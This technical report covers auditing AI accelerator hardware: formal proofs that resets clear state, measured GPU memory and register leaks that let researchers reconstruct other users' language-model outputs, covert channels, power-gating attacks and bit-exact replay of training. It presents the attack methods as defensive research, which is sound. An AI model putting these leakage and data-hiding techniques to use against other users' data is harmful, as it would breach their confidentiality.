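This makes the method useful against hardware Trojans as well as accidents. An auditor doesn't have to run 1,000 jobs or guess the trigger, because the solver checks every value the counter could hold. If the proof succeeds, she knows that a weekly reset stops any counter in the RTL from reaching 90 days. But a Trojan triggered by a particular input after the reset can pass, since it would respond to that input the same way whatever the chip had done before.

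The proof assumes that the inputs keep known values while the start-up code runs. It also requires the auditor to trust the solver, the software that turns the RTL into formulas, and 250 lines of the researchers' own code. The researchers excluded supply-chain attacks, power draw and electromagnetic emissions. They ran the processor on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can configure to behave like another circuit, rather than on a chip made for the purpose.

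### When some old data has to stay

Moroze wanted the same guarantee for a more capable chip based on OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips. OpenTitan has a buffer for data that arrives over SPI, a common serial connection. Only an outside device can write to this buffer, so start-up code can't clear it, which makes deterministic start impossible.

He therefore proved a different property, output determinism, which requires that the chip's outputs on every tick after a reset depend only on the inputs it has received since the reset. For an observer who can see every output pin, this is equivalent to the reset clearing the chip's state. Old data can stay inside the chip as long as it never affects the outputs.

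He worked on a subset of OpenTitan that he called MicroTitan. It has a processor, 8 KB of main memory, three kinds of serial connection (UART, SPI and USB) and four clocks. With about 4,300 flip-flops, it is three times the size of Notary's design and a fifth the size of the full OpenTitan.

To handle the design's multiple clocks, Moroze split the design into four parts and checked each separately. When he checked one part, he let the signals from the others take any value consistent with the properties he was proving about them. The result therefore holds however the clocks line up.

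For the part that contains the processor, he simulated the start-up code with symbols, as in Notary, and checked the outputs on every tick. For most of the rest he used induction, comparing a copy containing old data with a copy that had zeros in the same places. To cover any number of ticks, he showed that their outputs matched just after reset, and that if the copies agreed on everything relevant on one tick, they would still agree on the next.

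The work exposed several ways in which old data might escape:

- Software could read one byte that had arrived over the UART before the reset. MicroTitan's start-up code clears this byte, but the OpenTitan team also accepted a change to the hardware.
- The SPI circuit could send one old byte to a connected device.
- Software that changed an SPI setting at exactly the right moments might be able to read seven old bits, though the chip may be too slow for this to work.
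- The USB circuit might send old data from its buffer. Moroze couldn't confirm this, but he couldn't rule it out either.

He also found a harmless-looking flaw in the circuit that resets the USB connection. Fixing all five problems took 76 lines of code, and no fix used more than an extra 1.64 per cent of the test FPGA's logic. The start-up code has 44 instructions and takes about half a millisecond to run. The complete set of proofs takes 3 hours and 42 minutes on one processor core.

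These overheads are small for leaks that ordinary tests could easily have missed, but the proof has gaps. Moroze removed the circuit that stops the processor's clock to save power, because his tools would have struggled with it, and accelerators use such circuits widely. He connected the results for the four parts with a paper argument that no software has checked. He also found and reported several bugs in the program that translated the RTL for his tools. A mistranslation could lead the solver to prove something about the wrong circuit.

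### Clearing timing state between jobs

A rented machine may switch between customers' jobs many times a second, too often for a full reset. The operating system replaces the contents of the registers that programs can see, but one job can still affect how fast the next one runs. For example, if a job fills part of a cache, the next job waits longer for its own data. At 1,000 switches a second, a leak of one bit per switch could reveal a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second.

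*AutoCC* (Orenes-Vera, Yun and colleagues, 2023) adapts the two-copy method to find such leaks. Both copies start from the same reset state and then run different jobs for any length of time. At the switch, the copies must match in everything the operating system manages. They then receive identical inputs, and the solver searches for a tick on which their outputs differ. Because it compares outputs tick by tick, it finds differences in timing as well as in values.

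The researchers tried four open-source designs: a small processor called Vscale, a larger 64-bit processor called CVA6, a memory-access accelerator called MAPLE and an encryption accelerator. The solver found problems in all of them, including these:

| Design | Problem | Ticks needed to show it | Tool time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vscale | An interrupt stalled the processor's pipeline | 9 | Under 10 minutes |
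| CVA6 | Invalid data from the instruction cache affected which instruction came next | 76 | Under 30 minutes |
| CVA6 | Part of the data cache stayed valid after a flush | 80 | Under 6 hours |
| MAPLE | The next job could learn the value of a configuration register | 23 | Under 3 hours |
| Encryption accelerator | A request was still in the pipeline at the switch | 42 | Under 1 minute |

The researchers fixed CVA6 and MAPLE, reran the tool to confirm that the problems were gone, and contributed the fixes to both projects. The encryption accelerator may be the most relevant case for an auditor. Accelerators often assume that their pipelines are empty when a new job begins, and its fault appeared when that assumption failed.

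A clean result from AutoCC is usually weaker evidence than Notary's proof. The solver often runs out of time or memory before covering every possible run length, so it can report only that it found no difference within, say, 80 ticks. A job counter that starts at zero will not reach 1,000 in that time. Notary avoids this problem because its copies can start in any state, including one where the counter is already at 999.

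Once designers know which state affects timing, they can give the operating system an instruction to clear it. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of New South Wales added such an instruction, fence.t, to CVA6. In its first version, fence.t clears the caches inside the processor core and the tables used to predict which instructions will come next. In tests, it closed all five timing channels they measured. They reported that a later version, which clears all the core's hidden state, causes a slowdown of about 2 per cent and needs negligible extra hardware.

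That overhead is small, but CVA6 is a fairly simple processor. MI6, an experimental processor that executes instructions out of order, has a similar instruction and other protections. Its designers reported an average slowdown of about 16 per cent for protected programs.

The time it takes to clear the state can also be a channel. If a flush takes longer when the cache is fuller, the next job can measure the delay. Orenes-Vera and colleagues note that AutoCC misses this channel in its usual mode, which waits for both copies to finish the flush before comparing them, but can detect it if the comparison begins when the flush does.

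### Tracking information flow

An auditor can use information-flow tracking, which attaches a label to each secret and follows it through one copy of the design, instead of comparing two copies. The simplest form labels a result "secret" if any of its inputs had that label.

In the toy circuit, the auditor labels all four registers before the reset. The reset removes the labels from *x*, *t* and *n*, but *w* keeps its label. The command "multiply 2" passes that label to *t*, which goes to the output, so the auditor finds the leak. With the start-up write, *w* loses its label first and nothing secret reaches the output.

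The simple rule also gives false alarms. After "multiply 0", the total is 0 whatever the weight was, yet *t* still gets a label. More precise rules avoid some of these alarms but take more computing. With the two-copy method, the solver reports a problem only when it finds two starting states that lead to different results in the model.

According to Orenes-Vera and colleagues, much of the work on information flow in hardware tracks labels during simulation, so it finds only the leaks that the chosen tests exercise. Other researchers check labels in the source code before anything runs. Athalye and colleagues cite HyperFlow, a RISC-V processor whose designers verified its information flows this way, including those through timing.

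Labels used during design add nothing to the finished chip. A chip could also track labels while it runs, but one label for every stored bit would double the storage and require extra circuits to update the labels. An accelerator with many gigabytes of memory would need as many again for the labels, though one label for a whole block of data would take much less space.

### How far the proofs scale

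Of the designs with a complete proof described here, MicroTitan has the most flip-flops, at 4,300. CVA6 is a more complex processor, but AutoCC searched it only up to a limited number of ticks. None of these teams tried to verify a GPU or any other AI accelerator.

Memory size is one obstacle, because the start-up code clears memory in a loop and the solver has to follow every step. Moroze estimates that the main MicroTitan proof would take hundreds of hours if MicroTitan had 128 KB of memory, as Notary does, instead of 8 KB. An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB, about ten million times as much as MicroTitan. Even if the time rose only in proportion to memory size, the proof would take almost 4,000 years.

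Engineers should be able to avoid most of this work by proving once that the loop visits every address and writes a zero to each one. The work would then no longer grow with the size of the memory. Moroze suggests reasoning about loops at this higher level but didn't implement it.

Complex logic is harder to work around. Orenes-Vera and colleagues report that the time a tool needs grows exponentially with the size of the design and the number of ticks. Moroze saw the same pattern in queues, which hold data moving between parts of a chip. The proof took 564 seconds for one 8-bit-wide queue with eight places, but 43 seconds for a 17-bit-wide queue with four. Accelerators have many queues, with far more places than these.

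Engineers usually divide the design and check it block by block. An H100 uses 132 copies of the same processing unit, so they could prove a property of one and apply it to all. The connections between blocks are harder. To check one block, engineers assume that its neighbours send it nothing that depends on an earlier job, and they then have to prove that assumption for each neighbour. If they skip one, such as a memory controller whose supplier won't share its RTL, that block could hold hidden state that the other proofs would not reveal.

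Better solvers would also help. Moroze describes earlier work by Lee and Sakallah, who handled whole numbers instead of single bits. They proved that 41 bits in a small commercial Arm processor could keep arbitrary old values without affecting its outputs. This is encouraging because the design is commercial, but the processor is tiny compared with a training chip.

### From the design to the delivered chip

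An outside auditor usually can't run these proofs, because vendors rarely release their RTL. A vendor could run them itself, but then the auditor would have to take its word for the result. It would be better for the vendor to let the auditor choose the tools and run them on its premises. She would also have to confirm that the chip's layout was produced from the RTL she checked. Chip designers already have software that checks whether a list of gates does the same thing as the RTL, and she could ask to see it run.

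She also needs the firmware. In Notary and MicroTitan, the model included the start-up code, and neither proof would have succeeded without it. On an accelerator, the vendor's firmware may decide which memories to clear and when. A proof covers only the firmware version the engineers modelled. If the vendor can update the firmware, each update needs a new proof, or at least a check that the code that clears memory hasn't changed.

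Flash memory raises a different problem, because its purpose is to keep data across resets. Moroze left it out of MicroTitan and said that how to include it was an open question. An auditor could add the flash to her list of exceptions, but she would then have to prevent jobs from writing to it, or one job could leave a message there for the next.

The solver also works with an idealised circuit in which every bit is either 0 or 1. In a real chip, a flip-flop can hover briefly between the two if its input changes just as the clock ticks. Engineers call this metastability, and resets can cause it. When two parts of a chip share a clock but have separate resets, resetting one can change a signal just as the other reads it. *Comprehensive and Automated Static Tool Based Strategies for the Detection and Resolution* says that the resulting faults are random and hard to diagnose in the laboratory.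 Moroze assumed that MicroTitan had no such faults. His proof also does not account for power draw.

The proof holds for a delivered chip only if the fabrication claim is also true. If a factory adds a counter and doesn't connect it to the reset wire, the counter can reach 90 days no matter how often the owner resets the chip.

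## Measuring what real accelerators keep and leak

A customer who only rents a chip can test what it keeps after a job or a reset, even though she can't run proofs over its RTL.

### Writing a pattern and looking for it

The auditor fills part of the chip's memory with a recognisable value, called a canary, then ends the job or resets the device. As a new user, she reads the same kind of memory without writing to it first, and searches for the canary. If she finds it, the end of the job or the reset failed to keep the earlier data from the new user.

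The canary should be random and fairly long. A particular 64-bit value has less than a one in a trillion chance of turning up by accident in five megabytes of other data. Checking only for nonzero values is less reliable. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) reports tests on three devices with Arm GPUs that returned nonzero values but never the canary. Arm's engineers reviewed the results and concluded that the values did not come from another program.

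A device may leak even when a test reads only zeros. WebGPU, which lets web pages use the GPU, clears memory before a page can read it. Sorensen and Khlaaf saw only zeros through WebGPU on devices that leaked through other software, so an auditor should test through the lowest-level interface available.

She also has to repeat the test for each boundary she cares about. A chip may clear its memory when one virtual machine replaces another, but not when one program replaces another inside the same virtual machine.

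### Leftover data in local memory

Operating systems have long given each new program memory filled with zeros. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) warned that GPUs, which manage their own memory, did not guarantee this. Years later, Sorensen and Khlaaf found the same weakness in local memory, a small, fast store inside each of a GPU's compute units. They ran two short GPU programs, one that filled local memory with a canary and one that copied out whatever was there.

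| GPU vendor | Devices tested | Canary found | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT and RX 6700 XT, Ryzen 7 5700G | Yes | Optional clearing mode, from May 2024 |
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, iPad Air, MacBook Air (M2) | Yes | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips; the M2 still leaked in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Two phones | Yes | Firmware fix for some devices |
| Imagination | One phone | No, but Google found the leak on other devices | Fix released in December 2023 |
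| Arm | Three devices | No | Arm said its devices were unaffected |
| Nvidia | GeForce RTX 4070 | No | Nvidia said its devices were unaffected |
| Intel | One small desktop computer | No | No reply to the researchers |

The RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 65,536 bytes of local memory each, or about 5.5 MB in total. The researchers could recover essentially all of it each time they ran the reading program. Over one query to a language model with seven billion parameters, the leak added up to 181 MB. By combining this data with the model's public weights, they could reconstruct another user's chat responses with only a few wrong words. They had replaced one of the chat software's multiplication routines with a more conventional one to simplify the demonstration.

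One of AMD's drivers already cleared local memory, but with a separate program that ran after each job. Another user's program could enter the queue between the job and the clearing program. An auditor who waited a second before looking for her canary would have found clean memory and missed the leak.

All the devices in the table are consumer products. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reported the researchers' view that AI software in data centres might also be affected. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, a security bulletin last revised in July 2025, lists fixes for the MI210, MI250, MI300A and MI300X accelerators. This suggests that these accelerators leaked too, although AMD did not publish how much.

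AMD's fix is a new operating mode that stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them. It is off by default because it can slow down machines that several processes share. A customer who rents an MI300X therefore can't assume that the GPU clears old data, even with up-to-date drivers. She could ask the provider whether the mode is on, then run a canary test to check the answer.

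AMD later disclosed a similar flaw in global memory, the GPU's main memory. *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* lists AMD's consumer graphics cards as affected, but not its MI100 to MI300X accelerators. In August 2025, AMD (2025) reported that an attacker might be able to read leftover data from a driver in its secure processor, which runs AMD's own firmware. AMD rated the flaw low severity, but a canary test could easily miss it because ordinary users can't reach that processor's private memory.

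### Stale registers

Although tests found no local-memory leak on Nvidia GPUs, *Whispering Pixels* (Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert, 2024) recovered old register values from an Nvidia RTX 2070, as well as from two Apple devices and a Samsung phone with a Qualcomm GPU.

The Apple and Qualcomm GPUs left registers uncleared when a program ended. On the Nvidia GPU, the researchers could recover only values that the earlier program had written out to memory, and only from half of each group of 32 threads. Those values were still enough to reconstruct text that another program was processing with GPT-2, a small language model. The researchers reported no errors in the reconstruction, which took 22.5 seconds per token (a word or part of a word).

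They also measured how fast one program could send data to a cooperating program by leaving it in the registers for the other to read. The speed reached up to 413 million bits per second on an Apple GPU, 241 million on the Nvidia one and 19 million on the Qualcomm one.

An auditor could easily have missed this leak, because a canary test written in a normal GPU programming language would not have detected it. The vendors' compilers never produced code that read a register's old contents, so the researchers had to edit the machine code by hand.

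Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm reproduced the problem in 2023 and said they were working on fixes. None appears to have announced one since. AMD, whose chips the researchers had not tested, published its own notice in August 2024. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, last revised in February 2026, offers the same optional mode for the same four accelerators.

Nobody appears to have published a test for stale registers on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The RTX 2070 is a gaming card from 2018, so results from it are weak evidence of whether an H100 or a Blackwell chip leaves stale data in its registers.

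### What a digital reset does not clear

Even if a reset sets every register and memory cell to zero, the chip can retain physical traces of what it held before.

The simplest trace is electric charge. DRAM, the type of memory in an accelerator's high-bandwidth stacks, stores each bit as a charge that leaks away, so the chip normally refreshes it every 32 or 64 milliseconds, though most cells hold their charge for much longer. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) cites an experiment in which a chip cooled to −50 °C kept 99.9 per cent of its data for minutes without power. At that rate, if errors are independent, a 256-bit key would survive intact about 77 per cent of the time.

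That experiment used ordinary memory. High-bandwidth memory should behave similarly, but nobody appears to have published a measurement on an accelerator. High-bandwidth memory is also harder to exploit, because the stacks share a package with the processor and a thief can't unplug them and read them in another machine. The thief would have to restart the accelerator and read the memory before its firmware cleared it. An auditor can try this attack by writing a canary, cutting the power for one second, then ten, then a minute, and reading the memory each time the power returns.

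Ageing leaves a trace that forms more slowly but lasts longer. A transistor that holds the same value for hours slows down slightly, and the change depends on whether the value was 0 or 1. In *Pentimento*, Drewes, Althoff and colleagues (2023) measured this on FPGAs, the type of configurable chip on which Athalye and colleagues ran their verified processor.

Researchers put a new FPGA in an oven at 60 °C and held each of 64 wires at a random value, 0 or 1, for 200 hours. Each hour, they loaded a second design that timed signals along the wires. They compared how long rising and falling signals took, since ageing affects the two differently. On the shortest wires, which signals took 1,000 picoseconds to cross, the difference had shifted by one or two picoseconds by the end, in opposite directions for wires that had held 1 and wires that had held 0. Their sensor measured in steps of 2.8 picoseconds,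 so they averaged many readings to detect the shift. They then reversed the values for another 200 hours, and the wires partly recovered.

Drewes and colleagues report that the method also worked on FPGAs rented from Amazon, which wipes them between customers. The attacker has to get the same physical chip and know where the earlier customer's wires ran.

This attack is harder on a GPU because the next customer can't build a timing sensor inside it, as she can on an FPGA. Training also changes the weights at every step, so few wires would carry the same weight for hours. Encryption keys and settings are more exposed because they can stay constant for weeks, and a malicious designer could still build a sensor into the chip. A proof that reset clears the state in the RTL would not cover this trace, because the solver doesn't model ageing.

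Ageing also affects SRAM, the memory in caches. When an SRAM cell powers on, it settles at 0 or 1 depending on small differences between its transistors, and holding one value for a long time changes those differences. In *Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs* (2022), researchers stored a black-and-white image in each of six commercial 64-kilobit chips at 85 °C, then compared the chips' power-on states with those recorded beforehand. They could make out the image after as little as four hours of storage. One chip gave a partial image, and combining several gave a better one.

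*Hiding Information for Secure and Covert Data Storage in Commercial ReRAM Chips* (2024) points out that someone could use the effect deliberately. Filling a 64-kilobit chip in four hours is a rate of fewer than five bits per second, but all the cells age at the same time, so a larger memory would hold more data after the same four hours. Neither paper tested an accelerator, and anyone recovering the data would need to read the cells' raw power-on values before start-up code overwrote them.

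Heat is the shortest-lived of these traces. A job can warm the chip to send a 1 and let it cool to send a 0. Pustelnik and colleagues cite a GPU channel that reached 8.75 bits per second this way. Heat can also carry a message across a reset that takes milliseconds, because the chip's temperature barely changes in that time. But if the next user takes one reading and can distinguish 32 temperature levels, she learns at most five bits. Waiting for the chip to cool would remove those bits.

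### Leaks between jobs that share a chip

Two jobs that run at the same time can communicate without either reading the other's data. The sender uses a shared cache heavily to send a 1 and leaves it alone to send a 0. The receiver repeatedly times its own memory accesses, which take longer when the sender is competing for space. Clearing memory between jobs doesn't prevent this, because the leak happens while both are running.

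Pustelnik and colleagues collected the fastest reported rates for such channels on GPUs. The table below compares some of them with the rates of the stale-register and heat channels, and shows how long each channel would take to send a key or a large model's weights.

| Channel | Bits per second | 256-bit key | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale registers (RTX 2070) | 241 million | 1 microsecond | 9 hours |
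| Competition for arithmetic units or memory | 4 million | 64 microseconds | 23 days |
| Links between GPUs | 4 million | 64 microseconds | 23 days |
| Competition for caches | 400,000 | 0.6 milliseconds | 8 months |
| Tables that translate memory addresses | 81,000 | 3 milliseconds | 3 years |
| Heat | 8.75 | 29 seconds | 29,000 years |

The comparison also lists 24 megabytes per second for a channel through the network inside an Nvidia chip. This may be a misprint for megabits, since the researchers describe their own channel as the first to reach hundreds of megabits per second.

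All these rates require a cooperating sender, such as a malicious program inside the victim's job. A spy who only watches an innocent job usually learns much less. The experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates could be higher or lower on the GPUs that developers now use for training.

An auditor can measure such a channel by writing a sender and a receiver and counting the errors. If the sender transmits *R* bits per second and each arrives wrong with independent probability *e*, the useful rate is

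*C* = *R* × [1 + *e* log₂(*e*) + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)]

If the channel carries four million bits per second and 10 per cent of them are wrong, *C* is about 2.1 million bits per second. This figure applies only to the sender and receiver tested, and a better-designed pair might leak more. The measurement therefore gives a lower limit on leakage, while the exit claim needs an upper limit.

Removing the sharing is more convincing. AMD's optional mode should stop most contention inside the GPU because it prevents processes from running side by side. A laboratory that rents whole machines avoids other tenants, though jobs on different machines may still share network links.

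### Power gating and training data

A chip can also leak information through power gating, which saves power by switching off idle blocks. These blocks take time to wake up, so a program can time a block to estimate how recently someone else used it.

*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) showed this on AMX, a matrix-multiplication unit that Intel builds into the cores of its recent Xeon server processors. The same multiplication took about 50 clock cycles if the unit had just been in use. After progressively longer idle periods, it took 600, 6,000, 9,000 and finally 20,000 cycles. Neither holding the processor's clock speed constant nor turning off its ordinary sleep states removed the effect.

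The researchers used these delays to guess whether a particular text had been in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on. The test model had 24 layers but stopped after 12 if it was confident enough, which left the matrix unit idle for longer. A spy program on the same core timed its own multiplication after each query to measure the delay. It correctly identified 78 per cent of the texts that had been in the training data and 84 per cent of those that had not, for an overall accuracy of 81 per cent.

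Those rates would be less useful for searching a large collection. If one in 100 candidate texts had been in the training data, about 95 per cent of the texts the spy program flagged would be false alarms. The attack also requires that the model's workload depend on its confidence and that the spy program run on the victim's core.

A related test used a model that sends each input to one of two sub-networks, called "experts". The spy program could always tell which expert had run when one was at least eight layers deeper than the other. With a difference of four layers it was right 82 per cent of the time, and with two layers it did no better than chance. Models whose experts are all the same size should therefore be much less exposed to this attack.

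Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released firmware for its servers that blocks the most serious variants. Keeping the matrix unit awake all the time hides the differences but raises power consumption by up to 12 per cent. Keeping it in its deepest sleep state between uses makes programs up to 35 per cent slower. Kalyanapu and colleagues prefer to switch it off whenever the processor changes jobs, which raises power consumption by 2 to 12 per cent.

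Kalyanapu and colleagues suggest that the matrix units in GPUs could leak in the same way, but they did not test any. An auditor could test this fairly easily by leaving a GPU idle for different lengths of time and timing one multiplication after each idle period.

### Nvidia's confidential-computing mode

Nvidia's Hopper and later GPUs have a mode that is meant to isolate customers from the owner of the machine. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's operating system can't read. The GPU keeps the customer's data in protected memory, and data is encrypted as it moves between the virtual machine and the GPU.

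*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning systems conference MLSys, is an independent analysis by researchers from IBM and Ohio State University. They did not have the source code for Nvidia's firmware, so they compared Nvidia's patents with its open-source driver, recorded the encryption operations in the software around it, and watched the traffic between the driver and the GPU.

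They found that the GPU divides the work among four components:

| Component | Job |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor | Starts the chain of trust and checks the system processor's firmware |
| GPU System Processor | Negotiates keys and manages the GPU |
| SEC2 | Sets up protected memory, signs reports on the GPU's identity, clears memory |
| Copy engine | Encrypts data as it moves in and out |

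The two sides set up 44 keys to protect the traffic between them, and the GPU hides 99.78 per cent of its control registers from the host. But when the driver sends a command to the system processor, it encrypts only the contents, so queue details such as the number of waiting messages stay visible. The host can also see the timing of commands and the signals that coordinate them. The exit claim fails unless the auditor lists this information among the declared outputs.

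The analysis supports Nvidia's account of how the mode protects bulk data on the link, but gives an auditor less evidence about the reset claim. Gu and colleagues could identify the component that clears memory and the path its commands take. But the firmware that does the clearing is closed, so observing the command being sent does not show that every buffer and register is empty afterwards. Pustelnik and colleagues noted in 2024 that Nvidia's published documents on the mode did not mention any protection against stale registers.

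The mode also requires the customer to trust Nvidia, so it can't settle a dispute like the one over the H20. Hiding the control registers protects a customer from a prying host, but it prevents an auditor who uses the host from examining them.

### Proof of erasure

An auditor who doesn't trust a chip to clear its own memory can fill all the memory that the vendor has declared with fresh random data, leaving no room there for old data. She then makes the chip prove that it has kept the random data.

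For an accelerator with 80 GB of memory and a link that carries 50 GB per second, the procedure is:

1. The auditor sends 80 GB of random data, which takes 80 / 50 = 1.6 seconds.
2. She sends a random key that the chip has not seen before.
3. The chip computes a keyed hash, a short value that depends on the key and on every bit of the data.
4. She computes the same hash on her own machine, and accepts the chip's answer only if it matches and arrives before a deadline.

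She has to send all 80 GB because a chip given a short seed could store only the seed and regenerate the data when needed. She also has to withhold the key until the data has arrived, because a chip that already had the key could compute the hash as the data came in and discard the data.

The deadline stops the chip from keeping much of the random data elsewhere. A chip that reads its memory at 3,000 GB per second needs about 27 milliseconds to read 80 GB, so the auditor might allow 30, assuming the chip can hash as fast as it reads. The link can bring in 1.5 GB in that time. A dishonest chip could therefore keep up to 1.5 GB of old data, store the displaced random data on another machine, and fetch it back while hashing the rest.

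The auditor also has to exempt a little memory for the program that computes the hash. Altogether, the amount of old data that a chip could keep and still pass is about

*H* = *S* + *E* + *B* × *T*

Here *S* is the memory the vendor did not declare, *E* is the exempt memory, *B* is the speed of any link to outside storage, and *T* is the time allowed for the answer.

She can reduce *B* to zero by connecting the chip only to her own machine. She has to do this before the first step and block or record everything the chip sends, because otherwise the chip could send the old data away before the test and fetch it back later. Isolation also stops the chip from getting the hash from another computer that has seen the random data and computed it. If *E* is 10 MB, the chip can still hold more than 300,000 256-bit encryption keys, so she should keep the exempt program as small as possible and clear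 its memory afterwards.

She can't reduce *S* by changing the test. Suppose a chip has 81 GB of memory but its vendor declares 80. The chip can move 1 GB of old weights into the undeclared part, store all the random data in the rest and return the correct hash on time. It behaves exactly like a chip that has only 80 GB.

Ordinary chips also have undeclared memory. Manufacturers include spare rows to replace faulty ones, and firmware processors have private memory. Error correction needs extra storage too. If a chip keeps eight check bits for every 64 bits of data, the check bits for 80 GB take up another 10 GB. A chip rigged to hide data could switch off error correction and use that space for old data.

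An auditor can ask the vendor to declare all of this memory and make it available for the test. X-rays might show whether the package contains an extra memory stack, but they would not easily reveal a few spare rows, and a hidden job counter needs only eight bytes.

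## Recomputing the training work on other hardware

An auditor who can't rule out a few hidden bytes on a chip can still check the chip's work by rerunning part of the training on other hardware, with the same program, data and seeds, and requiring every output bit to match. This bit-exact replay doesn't require the chip's RTL, layout or firmware. It shows whether the outputs are exactly what the declared program should produce, but not whether the chip holds hidden state or leaks secrets.

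### From checkpoint to comparison

At each training step, the chips process a batch of data, work out how each weight should change and update the weights. The result depends only on the program, the batch, the seed and the state left by the previous step (the weights and some running averages). If the developer saves that state in a checkpoint, an auditor can rerun the next step without repeating any earlier training.

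The procedure is:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the program, settings and data, and fixes the seed by a rule that leaves the chip no choice.
2. During training, it records which data went into each step, saves checkpoints and publishes their hashes.
3. The auditor picks steps at random.
4. She loads the checkpoint from before each chosen step, confirms that it matches its hash, and reruns the step on hardware from another source.
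5. She hashes her result and compares it with the hash that the developer published for the end of the step.

The developer must publish its hashes before it learns which steps the auditor will pick, or it could do only those steps honestly. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking deep-learning research, suggests picking the steps with the hash of the next blockchain block, which nobody knows when the developer publishes. A developer who distrusts only its own chips doesn't need to publish anything, because it can pick steps in secret and repeat them on other hardware.

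To recompute training steps, an outside auditor needs the weights and the data, which the developer may want to keep private. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes rerunning the steps inside a trusted enclave, a protected area of a processor. The auditor can choose a few layers of the model to check at a few steps. But she then has to trust whoever made the enclave, which may be no easier than trusting the accelerator.

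### Why honest chips disagree

Two chips can give different answers to the same sum even if neither has been tampered with. Most numbers used in training are in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Because of this rounding, the result depends on the order in which a chip adds the numbers.

A chip that adds 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in FP16, a common 16-bit format, can get either 1 or 0, depending on the order. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. If the chip starts with the last two instead, their exact sum is −65,503, which FP16 can't represent, so the chip rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

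A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different chips and programs group the numbers differently. This can change the answers users see. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which the same prompt, sent 1,000 times to the same model with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different answers.

Many checks therefore accept small differences. *SciCheck* has an auditor rerun a segment of the training, then measures how far her weights end up from the developer's, relative to how far the weights moved during that segment. This is a sensible way to catch someone who skipped the training. Tolerant checks can also catch a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model. *DiFR* distinguished a model compressed to 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output.

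They are much less useful against hidden data. Flipping the last bit of a 32-bit weight changes its value by roughly one part in ten million, which hardly affects the model. If the auditor's tolerance leaves one bit free in each of 70 billion weights, a checkpoint can carry 8.75 GB of hidden data. That is enough for more than 270 million 256-bit encryption keys, or for the weights of a second model with four billion parameters.

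The same problem affects models in use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts the remaining capacity at about 0.1 bits per output token, even when the verifier reruns the model with the same random seed. This is the worst case, in which the attacker controls every output. At 200 billion output tokens a day, it would amount to 2.5 GB daily.

Whole numbers avoid the rounding problem because they add up to the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a language model running entirely on whole numbers gave identical outputs on ARM and x86-64 processors. Baker and colleagues point out, however, that systems may differ in how they handle a total too large to store. But most training still uses floating-point numbers, so an auditor who wants an exact match has to reproduce the rounding.

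### Reproducing a GPU's multiplication on a CPU

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, which Nvidia's GPUs do in specialised circuits called Tensor Cores. Nvidia doesn't fully document how these circuits round. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out the rounding by feeding the circuits carefully chosen numbers. For example, they combined two huge numbers that cancel with several tiny ones. The tiny numbers missing from the result were the ones the chip had added together with the huge ones.

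On Ampere, the generation that includes the A100, the circuit adds the running total and the first eight products in one operation, then adds the next eight products. On Hopper, the next generation, the circuit adds all 16 products at once and keeps one more bit. Both cut off the extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

The researchers wrote these rules into a program that runs on an ordinary CPU. They tested it against three GPU generations (Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace) in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. In 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, every output bit matched the GPU's. The researchers concluded that Lovelace and Ampere chips add in the same way, but this is hard to reconcile with an example in the paper, where a short sum comes out as 0 on a Lovelace chip and 0.0020 on an Ampere chip.

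Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took the program between 41 and 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro. An H100 doing 400 trillion operations a second would need about a third of a millisecond. At that ratio, one second of GPU work takes the CPU more than a day and a half. Badash and colleagues argue that an auditor can tolerate this slowdown because she has to reproduce a computation only once. That is reasonable for one disputed multiplication, but a training step that occupies 1,000 GPUs for ten seconds would take the CPU more than 40 years to reproduce.

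*Hawkeye* also doesn't cover attention (how a language model relates words to one another), convolutions or whole models. Its tests called the Tensor Cores directly. Real software uses libraries that split large matrices into pieces and choose the order in which to combine them, so an auditor has to know that order too.

### Exact replay of inference

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) studied inference (running a trained model) using standard software with no special settings. The work won a best-paper award at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

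The first experiments tested whether a GPU gives the same result when it repeats a computation. Cankaya ran the same prompt ten times on each of seven Nvidia products and found no differences between the ten runs on any of them. Results also matched across separate cards of the same type, and between the H100 and H200, which belong to the same generation. Results differed between the A100 and H100.

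So most of the apparent randomness comes from changes in the conditions. A server may process a prompt alongside three others one minute and ten the next, and the library then groups the additions differently. To replay the work exactly, the auditor needs a record of:

- the type of GPU;
- the exact weights;
- the software versions;
- how the GPUs divided the work;
- how many prompts the GPU processed together at each pass.

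Cankaya did find true randomness in certain routines for models with compressed weights. These routines use atomic additions, in which parallel workers add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. An auditor could not reproduce that order from any record of the settings.

Cankaya also measured what an auditor would miss by replaying the work on another type of GPU and ignoring differences between the chips. When A100 and H100 runs used different attention software, their results differed by five to ten times the usual gap between the two chips. Changing the number of prompts processed together had an effect too small to distinguish from that gap.

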